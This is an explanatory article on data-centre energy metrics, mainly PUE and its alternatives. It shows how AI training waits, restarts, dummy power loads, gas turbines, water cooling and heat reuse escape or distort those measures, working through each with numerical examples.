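Total energy fell by 37.9%, while PUE fell by 13%. Removing the server fans accounted for 53.1% of the energy saving, and most of the rest came from the cooling plant.

That result depends heavily on how much energy the fans used in the air-cooled design. The published figures imply about 29% of IT energy, compared with 9% in the Vertiv and Nvidia analysis. If the fans in Tampa had used 9% and the PUE of the air-cooled design were still 1.43, switching to warm water would save about a fifth of the total energy instead of 38%. The PUEs before and after the switch would be the same in both cases.

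Ko and colleagues' simulation also treats liquid cooling as removing all the server fans, whereas Latif and colleagues' liquid-cooled server still had four. It leaves out conversion losses inside the servers, so the warm-water design's TUE is no higher than its PUE. Ko and colleagues checked their coolant temperatures against a separately built model and found close agreement, but the check didn't cover the cooling plant's electricity use or the air-cooled design.

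The same study uses a metric called energy use efficiency (EUE), which gives credit for reusing waste heat. It is unrelated to the "energy usage effectiveness" that Yuventi and Mehdizadeh proposed in 2013.

EUE = (energy reaching the compute components + heat reused) ÷ total facility energy

A higher EUE is better. If nobody reuses the heat, EUE is the inverse of TUE, so it rises from 0.50 in the air-cooled design to 0.80 with warm-water cooling. If someone reused all the heat in the water, it would reach 1.44. EUE can exceed 1.0 because it counts the same energy twice, first as electricity for the chips and then as reused heat. Ko and colleagues call 1.44 a theoretical upper bound because the heat has to be warm enough for its next use. Demand might also be too low to use that much heat, for example during summer in Florida.

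### Why PUE is still the standard

TUE fixes a fault in PUE, but the industry still uses PUE. Uptime Institute's *Does the spread of direct liquid cooling make PUE less relevant?* (2021) attributes PUE's dominance to its simplicity and its applicability to any data centre. To calculate PUE, an operator needs only two meter readings, both taken outside the servers.

Measuring TUE requires knowing how much power reaches the components inside each server. For tPUE, Hamilton suggested clamping a current sensor around every wire that feeds the circuit board, then subtracting the regulators' losses using the manufacturer's efficiency figure. But a regulator's efficiency changes with its load, so a single figure is only approximate. Some supercomputers built after Jaguar could report the power of individual components, but Latif and colleagues, working with modern AI servers in 2025, couldn't separate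 the fans' power from that of everything else. A cloud company with many types of server would have to solve this problem for each type, and a colocation company doesn't own its customers' machines.

People also disagree about what counts as computing. Patterson, Poole and colleagues include processors, memory and GPUs, and exclude fans, pumps, power supplies and voltage regulators. Disk drives are hard to classify, because much of their electricity goes to a motor that spins the disk. The group suggests counting all storage as compute for consistency. It excludes status lights and the small controllers that manage the server's hardware.

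New hardware will make it harder to separate compute energy from losses. Some designs move the last voltage regulator into the same package as the processor. A meter at the edge of the package would then count that regulator's losses as compute energy, and TUE would appear to improve only because those losses were counted differently. TUE was meant to solve this same problem in PUE, which counts losses inside the server as useful energy.

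Like PUE, TUE can also get worse when efficiency improves. If the air-cooled server in the earlier example got more efficient chips that did the same work with 750 W instead of 850 W, and nothing else changed, total power would fall from 1,200 W to 1,100 W. But TUE would rise from 1.41 to 1.47, because the fans, conversion losses and overhead would be larger relative to the computing. Neither metric shows whether the computing is useful.

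## Can a data centre waste computing energy and still report a good PUE?

Yes, extra IT load usually improves PUE even if it does no useful work, because part of a building's overhead is the same however busy the servers are.

### Why switching off idle servers makes PUE worse

A site's overhead has a fixed part and a part that grows with the IT load. Lighting and security are fixed, and so are the losses in a transformer that is switched on but carrying little power. Most of the cooling grows with the load, because servers that use more electricity give off more heat.

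Call the IT load L, the fixed overhead F, and the overhead that each extra megawatt of IT load adds v. Then:

Total power = L + vL + F

Dividing by L gives:

PUE = 1 + v + F/L

As L grows, the site spreads the same fixed overhead over more IT load, and PUE falls towards 1 + v. The formula captures the main effect, although chillers and power equipment don't respond exactly linearly to load.

Suppose a site has 10 MW of IT load, F is 1 MW and v is 0.05. The operator finds that 4 MW of that load is idle servers and switches them off:

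| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IT load | 10 MW | 6 MW |
| Overhead that grows with load | 0.5 MW | 0.3 MW |
| Fixed overhead | 1 MW | 1 MW |
| Total power | 11.5 MW | 7.3 MW |
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.22 |

The site does the same work with 37% less electricity, but its PUE gets worse. Conversely, if an operator with 6 MW of busy servers switched on another 4 MW of servers that did no useful work, the site's PUE would improve from 1.22 to 1.15 while its electricity use rose by 58%.

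The Green Grid has itself described how PUE rises when an operator moves its work onto fewer servers, because the IT load drops while much of the power and cooling equipment keeps running as before. It argues that this rise is useful because it shows that the building's equipment is now too large for its load and that the operator can save more by adjusting it.

That is true but incomplete. If the operator in the example then cut the fixed overhead from 1 MW to 0.6 MW, PUE would return to 1.15 and the site would save another 0.4 MW. But switching off the servers had already saved 4.2 MW, more than ten times as much, and the original PUE of 1.15 did not show that this saving was available.

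### Accelerators that wait

Some kinds of electricity waste are particular to large AI training runs. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes how thousands of accelerators train one model in lockstep. Each accelerator calculates adjustments to the model from its own share of the data, then they all exchange and combine their results. None can start the next round until the exchange is complete. An accelerator draws close to its maximum rated power while computing, but may draw little more than idle power during the exchange. For an H100, the drop is about 80%, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply.

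Training requires this exchange, so not all of the time is wasted, but accelerators also wait for avoidable reasons. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on AI data centres and the grid, lists "stragglers" and "pipeline bubbles" among the causes of fluctuating power. A straggler is a slow machine that holds up all the others. Pipeline bubbles are idle periods that occur when developers split a model's layers between chips, like stations on an assembly line, and some chips have nothing to work on yet.

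*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers had to design around slow GPUs in a 150 MW data centre with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. When part of the power system nears its limit, the operator has to slow some of the hardware. If even one GPU in a training job slows down, every other GPU in the job has to wait for it. Meta therefore prefers to spread the reduction in power evenly. To save 10 kW in a job with 1,000 GPUs, it is better to take 10 W from each than 100 W from a hundred of them, because the larger reduction would slow the whole job to the speed of those hundred.

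Accelerators draw less power while they wait, so waiting wastes a smaller share of a run's energy than of its time. Suppose accelerators wait for 10% of a run and their power falls by 80% while they do. If they normally account for 70% of the servers' power and the other parts still draw full power, a waiting server draws 44% of its full power. Waiting then uses just under 5% of the run's IT energy. At a site averaging 10 MW of IT load, that would be almost 0.5 MW that PUE doesn't count as waste, about a third of the 1.5 MW of overhead in the example above.

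In this case PUE can at least move in the right direction. If better software kept the accelerators busier and raised the average IT load from 9 MW to 10 MW, PUE would improve from 1.16 to 1.15. But it would improve just as much if the accelerators used the extra megawatt without doing any useful work.

Accelerators that never wait can also use more electricity than they need. Meta could set the GB200's power limit as high as 1,200 W. Simulations by Ardestani and colleagues suggested that lowering the limit to 1,000 W would cut each GPU's power by 16.7% but its performance by only 5%. Meta planned for 960 W, which let it fit more GPUs into the same power budget, and raised the limit to 1,020 W after measuring the racks.

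A site with a fixed number of GPUs could make the same change just to save electricity. If GPUs accounted for 70% of the 10 MW load, lowering each GPU's power limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W would cut the site's total power by about 11% and its computing by 5%. Its PUE would rise from 1.15 to 1.16.

### Capacity held for busy hours

Demand for inference, the use of a trained model to answer queries, rises and falls through the day, and users expect an answer within seconds. Companies therefore keep spare machines running with the model already loaded into memory.

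In Google's study of Gemini prompts, these idle machines used slightly more energy than the building's overhead did. PUE counts their electricity as IT energy, although an idle machine, like a chiller, does no useful computing. Some of this reserve is justified because it keeps the service reliable, just as some cooling is unavoidable.

How much power an idle server draws depends on its design. Luccioni and colleagues' measurements of the supercomputer that trained BLOOM imply that its servers drew about 37% as much power when idle as when training. That is much more than the 20% implied by the H100's drop, probably because the power drawn by a server's other parts doesn't fall as much when they are idle.

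### Failed runs and restarts

A large training run uses so many parts that some will fail before it ends. Since the accelerators work in lockstep, one broken GPU or network link can stop the whole job. Developers therefore save the model's state at regular intervals (checkpointing). After a failure, they restart from the last checkpoint and repeat any work done after it.

Developers have to decide how often to save. If saving takes s minutes and happens every t minutes, restarting takes r minutes, and failures occur every M minutes on average, the share of time lost is roughly:

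s/t + (t/2 + r)/M

The first term is the time the job spends saving. The second is the time it loses to failures, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. Suppose a job fails every ten hours, needs one minute to save and 20 minutes to restart. Saving every 40 minutes would lose about 9% of the time. Saving every 20 minutes would lose 10%, because the job would stop to save twice as often, and saving every 80 minutes would lose 11%, because each failure would destroy more work. The most effective remedy is to have fewer failures. If they came every 20 hours, the loss would fall to about 6%. (These inputs are illustrative, and systems that save in the background lose less.)

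The accelerators draw full power while they repeat lost work, but much less while they save or restart. At the power levels in the waiting example, losing 9% of the time would waste about 6% of the run's IT energy. The site's PUE would barely change, because repeated calculations use the same electricity and need the same cooling as new ones.

Restarts make up only part of the energy that developers use outside the final training run, as the accounts for Olmo 3 showed. Much of the rest goes into useful research, so not all of it is waste.

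### Where Nvidia's 60% figure comes from

In October 2026, TechRadar reported Nvidia's claim that as little as 60% of the power a data centre consumes goes to AI work, and that failures and restarts take 10% (Cawley, 2026). Nvidia made the claim in its marketing for DSX MaxLPS, a set of products for managing a data centre's power.

Nvidia has published it in several versions. The company blog post *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* blames cooling and inefficiencies in the racks, and says they "can mean" that about 60% of the electricity from the grid becomes useful AI work. In a more technical post, *Maximizing AI Factory Performance per Watt with NVIDIA DSX MaxLPS*, Nvidia gives a breakdown for a 100 MW site:

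| Use of the site's power | Amount | How PUE would count it |
|---|---|---|
| Facility overhead | 20 MW | Overhead |
| Losses in racks | 10 MW | IT |
| Failures, restarts and checkpointing | 10 MW | IT |
| Available for AI work | 60 MW | IT |

The breakdown had appeared in May, before the October headline, in *Increasing Compute Density, Agentic and Physical AI* (2026), slides that Nvidia prepared for the board of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The site in the slides is ten times as large, at 1,000 MW, but the deductions are the same 20%, 10% and 10%. The share left for AI output is given as "60-70%", so 60% was the bottom of a range.

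None of these versions presents the figure as an average of measured sites. The technical post calls it "one representative power-budget view". Nvidia also has a commercial interest in a large gap between the power a site buys and the power its GPUs use. It sells both the GPUs and the MaxLPS software, and projects that MaxLPS, combined with better planning, could let operators fit up to 40% more of its new Rubin GPUs into the same power budget. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach*, which covered Nvidia's presentation of the products at a chip conference, judged that the computing performance Nvidia promised for a 100 MW site was estimated, not measured.

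It's also unclear whether all 40 MW is lost electricity. In the slides, the rack deduction is labelled "Max-P vs MaxLPS", which suggests that it compares the maximum power an operator reserves for a rack with the smaller amount it would reserve with Nvidia's products. The technical post gives an example in which the reservation for a rack of GB200s falls from 125 kW to 90 kW. Power that an operator reserves but never draws is wasted capacity, not wasted energy. Yet the same post treats the 10 MW of rack losses as separate from unused reservations. A loss of that size would be plausible, since power conversion inside a rack loses about a tenth of the rack's input power.

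The 10 MW figure for failures is also ambiguous. Nvidia describes it as power that is "unavailable for AI load", but according to TechRadar's headline, failures and restarts consume it. A cluster that stops for 10% of the time loses a tenth of its computing capacity, but it uses less than a tenth of its electricity while stopped, because idle accelerators draw less power.

Unused reservations are a problem for companies that can't get enough power. Ardestani and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of the power capacity in Meta's data centre was stranded because of how the racks were arranged. Some main switchboards had plenty to spare, while 13% were within 50 kW of their 3 MW limit. Because Meta wanted all the GPUs in a job to run at the same power, the fullest switchboards limited the whole cluster. PUE can't show this directly, since unused power capacity doesn't count towards either total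 facility energy or IT equipment energy.

Even if Nvidia's breakdown is accurate, PUE would reflect only half of the gap between the power the site draws and the power that does AI work. The 100 MW site has 80 MW of IT load, so its PUE is 1.25, and it would still be 1.25 if the rack losses and failures disappeared and all 80 MW did AI work. The breakdown also assumes a fairly inefficient building by the standards of the large cloud companies. At Google's average PUE of 1.09, overhead would take only about 8 MW, and the same rack losses and failures would leave about 72 MW for AI work.

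### Why training makes a cluster's power swing

Some operators deliberately run computation just to use electricity, because a training cluster's power demand can rise and fall too quickly for the grid. When tens of thousands of GPUs start and stop together, their combined demand can swing by tens or even hundreds of megawatts. In the training job that Choukse and colleagues recorded, most of the variation occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference doesn't cause similar patterns because its queries don't keep thousands of chips synchronized.

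The frequency of the swings matters as well as their size. A long transmission line or the shaft of a power-station turbine has natural frequencies at which it oscillates easily. Repeated changes in demand at one of those frequencies can build up a large oscillation, which could destabilise the grid or crack the shaft. Choukse and colleagues cite an incident in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida set off oscillations that spread through the grid and stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. The unit's power swings were about 200 MW, and the synchronised part of a large training job's load could be much bigger.

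The swings can also damage the data centre itself. Batteries, generators and cooling systems are malfunctioning or wearing out far sooner than expected, according to The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026).

Grid companies may therefore limit how fast a site's demand can change, how far it can vary within a second or so, and how much of the variation can fall at dangerous frequencies. An operator can meet these limits by storing energy or by keeping the GPUs' power draw high when their workload is light.

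### Computation whose only purpose is to use power

Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, tested both approaches. Their program Firefly monitors each GPU's activity and, whenever it drops, starts multiplying matrices to no useful result. Firefly could raise a GPU's power draw to its full rated level, and it slowed training by less than 5%. But it needed many CPU cores to check the GPUs every millisecond, and a fault in the dummy work could crash the training job.

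Newer GPUs have a version of this built in. On the GB200, an operator can set a minimum power, a limit on how fast power rises or falls, and a delay before the GPU powers down after its work ends. Choukse and colleagues simulated the effect on a recorded training job, with the minimum set at 90% of the GPUs' rated power. The smoothing increased the job's energy use by 10.5%.

The hardware can't always smooth the load enough. Operators can't set the minimum above 90% of the GPUs' rated power, and the GPUs briefly peak at 110%, so demand can still vary by 20% of the rating. If a grid company allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the operator would also need another method, such as Firefly.

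Sources also disagree about how long the built-in feature lasts. Choukse and colleagues say its lifetime is limited but reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use, and calls the feature impractical in the long term. Oracle makes that case while presenting its own software, which also fills the dips with dummy work.

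Meta also uses software. Its program runs on every GPU and constantly sends pointless calculations to the circuits that normally do the AI work. It times those calculations, and when they slow down, a sign that the training job needs the circuits, it yields to the job. Ardestani and colleagues report that the program removed the training pulses from a region-wide cluster's power demand while reducing performance by less than 3%.

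Meta's program can draw almost 800 W per GPU, so if all 83,000 GPUs paused at once, it could add up to 66 MW of dummy load. The average would be far lower because the GPUs are usually busy. If they were paused 10% of the time, the dummy load would average up to 6.6 MW, or about 4% of the site's 150 MW.

Energy storage avoids most of this waste. A battery or a bank of capacitors charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges while they compute, so the grid supplies roughly the average power. Choukse and colleagues consider storage in the racks the best solution for the regular swings, though it costs more and making the equipment causes emissions. They would combine it with the GPUs' built-in smoothing at the start and end of a job, because storage alone would have to be very large to handle those changes. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that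 racks with capacitors can smooth changes lasting from milliseconds to seconds, but only larger batteries elsewhere on the site can cover minutes.

### How dummy load affects PUE

Servers use the electricity for dummy calculations, so it counts as IT energy. The table compares two ways of smoothing demand at the site with 10 MW of IT load, 1 MW of fixed overhead and a v of 0.05. It assumes that dummy load adds 10.5% to IT energy, as in Choukse and colleagues' simulation, and that a battery outside the racks loses 0.1 MW through charging and discharging.

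| | IT load | Overhead | Total power | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 10.00 MW | 1.50 MW | 11.50 MW | 1.15 |
| Dummy load on the GPUs | 11.05 MW | 1.55 MW | 12.60 MW | 1.14 |
| Battery outside the racks | 10.00 MW | 1.60 MW | 11.60 MW | 1.16 |

The dummy load uses 1.1 MW more than no smoothing and improves PUE. The battery uses only 0.1 MW more but worsens PUE because its losses count as overhead. Over a full year, the dummy load would use about 8,800 MWh more than the battery, almost seven times the energy that Patterson and colleagues estimated for training GPT-3.

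Operators are unlikely to run dummy load just to improve their PUE. It lowers PUE by only 0.01, less than the 0.03 they could get by moving the IT meter, and it raises their electricity bill. They have a good reason to smooth their demand, and dummy load may be the quickest way to do it until they install enough storage. But two sites with the same PUE could differ by a tenth in how much of their IT energy goes to real training, and only an operator that tracks its dummy load separately would know.

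## What does PUE leave out beyond the electricity meter?

PUE compares two amounts of energy at one site. It doesn't reflect how much carbon dioxide the power plants emitted to supply that energy, how much water the cooling system used, whether anyone reused the waste heat, or what resources went into making the equipment. The Green Grid and others have proposed separate metrics for most of these effects, some of which can get worse when PUE improves.

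### The site with the better PUE can emit more

Christian Belady, who first presented PUE, also edited the paper that introduced its carbon equivalent. Belady, Azevedo and colleagues (2010), in *Carbon Usage Effectiveness (CUE)*, defined the new metric for The Green Grid:

CUE = emissions from total facility energy ÷ IT equipment energy

Emissions are in kilograms of CO2 equivalent and IT energy is in kilowatt-hours, both over a year. The lowest possible value is 0. If a site runs only on electricity, its emissions equal its total energy multiplied by the carbon intensity of that electricity, so:

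CUE = (total facility energy × carbon intensity) ÷ IT equipment energy = PUE × carbon intensity

The data centres that trained T5 and BLOOM show how far the two metrics can diverge. The table uses each training run's published PUE and carbon intensity, and scales both sites to 10 MW of IT load for a year.

| | T5's site, Taiwan | BLOOM's site, France |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.545 kg/kWh | 0.057 kg/kWh |
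| CUE | 0.61 kg/kWh | 0.07 kg/kWh |
| Total electricity | 98,100 MWh | 105,100 MWh |
| Emissions | 53,500 t | 6,000 t |

The site in Taiwan has a better PUE than the French site and uses 7% less electricity, but it emits nine times as much carbon. Lowering its PUE to 1.0 would barely help, because its CUE would still be 0.545. The French site would need a PUE of almost 11 to emit as much.

Buying clean power doesn't lower a data centre's carbon usage effectiveness (CUE). The Global Taskforce's *Harmonizing Global Metrics for Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2014), an agreement between The Green Grid and American, European and Japanese public bodies, excludes purchased offsets and renewable energy certificates from the calculation, so CUE is closer to gross emissions than to net emissions. A company can report its certificates separately as a "green energy coefficient", the share of its energy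 that they cover.

Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* uses CUE to compare regions, with a European average of 0.263 kg per kilowatt-hour of IT energy and higher figures for the United States and China.

### Do large US data centres use dirtier electricity than average?

In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led team (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) studied 403 U.S. hyperscale data centres that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. They estimated the carbon intensity of the sites' electricity at 545 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, 48% above the national average of 370 grams. An earlier version, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, put the difference at 52%. The team later switched to newer grid data, which lowered the intensity by about 3%, enough to explain the change.

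Guidi and colleagues started with 675 sites and kept the 403 whose floor area they could establish, checking them against maps and satellite images. They had the power capacity of 397 sites and used a statistical model to estimate it for the other six. They multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by an average load of 58%, which gave a total of 82 terawatt-hours. Other plausible loads gave totals from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. They didn't need PUE for this because the capacity figures already covered cooling and other overhead.

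They then assigned each site to its balancing authority, the organisation that matches electricity supply and demand in a region. They assumed each site drew on every power plant in its region in proportion to the plant's annual output. On this basis, fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity, nuclear 21% and renewables 25%, and the sites caused about 45 million tons of CO2.

The team acknowledges that this method has limits. It uses annual averages, so it can't show whether a site draws more power when the grid is cleaner or dirtier. It also describes the average plant in a region, whereas a new data centre may cause a particular gas plant to run more. The data don't separate AI sites from others, and they may miss generators that supply a data centre directly.

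A more serious problem is that the 48% doesn't fit the study's own fuel mix. Coal plants emit roughly 1 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and gas plants roughly 0.4 kg. In PJM, the region that includes Virginia, the study attributes 13.8% of the electricity to coal and 45.5% to gas. Those shares imply about 0.32 kg per kilowatt-hour, but the study uses 0.535 kg.

Dividing PJM's emissions by its fossil-fuelled electricity alone, which is 60% of the total, gives about 0.53. The methods section also labels its regional figures "combustion" intensities, which suggests that the team calculated them this way. The national average of 370 grams includes nuclear and renewable electricity, so the regional figures do not appear to be comparable with it.

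For all 403 sites, the study's mix of 15.2% coal and 38.2% gas implies emissions of about 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, somewhat below the national average. Total emissions would then be about 25 million tons instead of 45 million. This is only a rough check, but gas plants would have to emit as much as coal plants for the figure to reach 545 grams. The estimates of electricity use are still useful because they don't depend on the carbon figures. The claim that large data centres use unusually dirty electricity needs better evidence.

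### When the data centre burns its own gas

PUE starts from electricity, so it is difficult to apply when a site also buys fuel. Energy analysts distinguish site energy, the energy delivered to a building, from source energy, which also includes the losses in producing and delivering it. A power station typically burns about three kilowatt-hours of fuel to supply one kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a data centre added its gas and electricity together, the total would include the losses from burning gas on site but not those from producing and delivering the electricity it bought.

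The Global Taskforce therefore gives each kind of energy a weight relative to electricity:

| Energy delivered to the site | Weight |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.0 |
| Natural gas, fuel oil and other fuels | 0.35 |
| District chilled water, hot water or steam | 0.4 |

These are global averages. The American guide from 2011, *Recommendations for Measuring and Reporting Overall Data Center Efficiency*, weights gas at 0.31.

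Suppose a site has 10 MW of IT load and 0.5 MW of electrical overhead, and burns 4 MW of gas to drive its chillers. After weighting, the gas counts as 1.4 MW, so the PUE is 1.19. Without it, the PUE would be 1.45, and the site would look much worse than one that ran its chillers on purchased electricity.

When a data centre generates electricity on site, the fuel powers the computers as well as the cooling. The taskforce therefore converts IT energy to source energy too, using a factor that reflects the site's generator. The generator's losses then raise both halves of the ratio by the same proportion and cancel out. The taskforce intended this because it wanted PUE to measure how efficiently a site uses its electricity, not how the electricity gets there.

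Those losses can be far larger than the overhead. Test results for 2015 in the US Energy Information Administration's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* imply that gas turbines converted about 30% of their fuel's energy into electricity. Combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's hot exhaust to make steam and generate more electricity, converted about 45%. *Natural gas generators*, a textbook chapter from UTA Pressbooks, gives 55% to 60% for these plants.

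The table applies the EIA's efficiencies to a site with 10 MW of IT load and 1 MW of overhead. It uses the taskforce's figure of about 0.18 kg of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour of gas.

| | Gas turbine | Combined cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Gas burned | 36.7 MW | 24.4 MW |
| Lost as heat in generation | 25.7 MW | 13.4 MW |
| Electricity supplied | 11 MW | 11 MW |
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| CUE | 0.67 kg/kWh | 0.44 kg/kWh |
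| Emissions per year | 58,300 t | 38,900 t |

The simple turbine loses more than 25 times as much energy as the building's entire overhead uses, but PUE is the same in both columns. If the site weighted its gas at 0.35 but didn't convert its IT energy, the combined-cycle PUE would be 0.86, which is impossible because PUE can't be below 1. CUE reflects the difference between the turbines because Belady and colleagues require operators to count the actual emissions from on-site generators.

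The AI company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, uses gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data centre just across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. Gaffney (2026) reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the company brought in portable turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. By July 2026, state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines in Southaven, and the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW.

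If the turbines ran at full output and were 30% efficient, they would burn about 5,900 MW of gas and lose 4,100 MW of it as heat. A data centre using all the electricity they generated would have an overhead of about 300 MW, assuming a PUE of 1.2. Guidi and colleagues' method could miss the turbines because it would assign the data centre the average power mix of the surrounding grid.

Neither PUE nor CUE covers the noise and local air pollution that have made the plant controversial. Mississippi had allowed portable turbines to run for up to a year without air permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April over what it called an unpermitted power plant. Nguyen (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* that the company agreed with the state regulator in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines.

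The site still uses gas. In early November, *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the company was powering the Mississippi site with eight turbines made from jet engines, this time with permits. A week later, officials were still examining the likely effects of a proposed power plant for a Southaven data centre, according to *Air permit being discussed for Mississippi SpaceXAI* (Yepez, 2026).

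### Why evaporating water lowers PUE

Evaporation removes a lot of heat for very little electricity. Evaporating about 1.5 litres of water in a cooling tower removes one kilowatt-hour of heat, and the operator has to power only the pumps and fans. A chiller also needs a compressor, which might use 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity to move the same amount of heat.

Evaporation also helps when the chillers are running. Unlike a dry cooler, which works like a car's radiator, a cooling tower can cool water below the temperature of the outside air, especially in dry weather, when water evaporates faster. The chiller then needs less power because it has a smaller temperature difference to overcome, and the operator can switch it off on more days of the year.

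The industry's measure of this water is water usage effectiveness (WUE):

WUE = water used on site (litres) ÷ IT equipment energy (kWh)

Suppose a site with 10 MW of IT load can choose between two cooling systems. The first uses chillers and dry coolers, and the second removes all the servers' heat by evaporation:

| | Dry cooling | Evaporative cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 12.5 MW | 11 MW |
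| PUE | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Water evaporated per year | 0 | 131 million litres |
| WUE | 0 | 1.5 litres/kWh |

The evaporative system saves 13,140 MWh of electricity a year and uses 10 litres of water for every kilowatt-hour it saves. Using less electricity may save some water elsewhere, because many power stations evaporate water too. But to offset all the water the system uses, a power station would have to consume 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, several times what a typical coal or nuclear plant does. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends largely on how scarce water is near the data centre, which WUE doesn't measure.

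WUE can also be calculated from either water consumption or water withdrawal. Consumption is the water a site loses, mostly by evaporation, while withdrawal is all the water it takes in, including water it later returns. Evaporation leaves minerals behind in a cooling tower, so operators regularly drain and replace some of the water to keep them from building up. If the evaporative site drained 30 million litres a year, its WUE would be 1.5 by consumption and about 1.8 by withdrawal.

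### What the largest operators report about water

In August 2026 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's group used companies' published averages to compare the 20 largest data-centre operators, as ranked by Data Centre Magazine in 2025. Its summary, *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, shows that only 13 of the 20 publish both PUE and water usage effectiveness (WUE). The other seven publish no WUE.

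AWS had the lowest WUE, followed by Meta. When the group considered PUE and WUE together, Meta came first and AWS second. AWS paid for the research, though the group says it kept full control of the analysis and writing. Since the figures are public, others can check the ranking, but they can't easily correct for differences in how companies measure water. Some of the 13 companies report consumption, some report withdrawal, and others don't say which they report. For Google, the group calculated a value from the company's total withdrawals and electricity use.

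Companies also almost never state how much of the water in their WUE is treated wastewater and how much is drinkable. A site that cools its servers with treated wastewater may put much less strain on the local supply than its WUE suggests. The comparison also leaves out the water that power stations use.

The best operators do well on both PUE and water use, even though evaporative cooling improves the first and worsens the second. That trade-off applies to a choice between cooling systems for the same servers. Companies that design their own servers and buildings can also choose servers that tolerate warmer air, which reduces the need for both chillers and water, while colocation companies have to cool whatever equipment their customers bring. The Koomey group offers this difference as an explanation, but says other causes, including climate, need more research.

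### Why PUE doesn't change when a site sells its heat

Some operators pipe their waste heat to homes, greenhouses or offices. The Global Taskforce measures this with the energy reuse factor (ERF):

ERF = energy reused outside the data centre ÷ total facility energy

ERF ranges from 0, when none of the heat is used outside the data centre, to 1, when all of it is. PUE is the same either way, because exporting heat doesn't reduce the energy the data centre needs. Reusing heat inside the building, for example to warm a battery room, can improve PUE because the site then needs less energy for heating.

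Exporting heat can even make PUE slightly worse. Suppose the dry-cooled site pipes half its energy to a nearby heating network and needs another 0.2 MW of pumps to do so. Its total power rises from 12.5 to 12.7 MW and its PUE from 1.25 to 1.27. It exports 6.35 MW, so its ERF is 0.5 in plain kilowatt-hours. (The taskforce weights some forms of exported energy differently.)

Subtracting the exported heat would give the site a PUE of 0.64 and hide the fact that its cooling system was less efficient than the evaporative one. The Green Grid has a separate metric, energy reuse effectiveness, for operators who want to make that subtraction.

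Reusing the heat may still avoid far more emissions than the extra pumps cause. If the heat replaced 90%-efficient gas boilers and the network used it all year, it would avoid about 11,200 tons of emissions. The pumps would add only 700 tons, at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Real savings are often smaller, and ERF doesn't account for the heat's temperature or the fuel it replaces, so a high ERF alone doesn't prove a large saving. Some governments now regulate heat reuse as well as PUE.

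### Emissions from making the equipment

PUE and CUE cover only a data centre's operation, so they leave out embodied carbon. Belady and colleagues considered emissions from manufacturing important, but thought including them would make CUE "far too difficult to measure, calculate, or use". The Global Taskforce kept the same boundary four years later.

By a recent estimate, making the AI hardware used for Olmo 3 produced 172 tons of emissions, or 4% of the project's total. If the project's electricity had been as clean as BLOOM's, that share would have been about 20%.

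Cleaner electricity also weakens the case for replacing old equipment. Suppose a new cooling plant would save 1,000 MWh a year and making it would emit 500 tons. It would improve PUE by the same amount on any grid, but offsetting the emissions from its manufacture would take 15 months on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour and almost nine years on one that emits 0.057 kg.

### Can several metrics together fill the gaps?

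PUE was not designed to cover carbon, water or manufacturing, so its defenders can fairly say that these omissions are not faults in the metric. The Green Grid proposed CUE as an addition to PUE, and the Global Taskforce recommends plotting several metrics on one chart so that operators can see when improving one makes another worse.

The table does this for the site with 10 MW of IT load, with electricity at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour:

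| | Dry cooling | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling with heat export |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| CUE | 0.50 kg/kWh | 0.44 kg/kWh | 0.51 kg/kWh |
| WUE | 0 | 1.5 litres/kWh | 0 |
| ERF | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Site emissions per year | 43,800 t | 38,500 t | 44,500 t |
| Emissions avoided elsewhere | 0 | 0 | up to 11,200 t |

An operator choosing on PUE alone would pick evaporative cooling. All four metrics together show that this choice uses water, and that the design with the worst PUE is the only one that reuses its heat. That design could have the lowest emissions of the three, at about 33,300 tons, once the avoided boiler emissions are subtracted. None of the four metrics shows this, because CUE covers only the site's own energy and ERF doesn't measure carbon.

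The metrics also don't show how much water is worth using to avoid a ton of emissions. An operator in a desert and one beside a large river could reasonably choose differently. Combining the metrics into one score would only hide that judgement. The taskforce warns that a chart can also influence it, because the choice of which metrics to plot and where each axis ends gives some metrics more weight than others.

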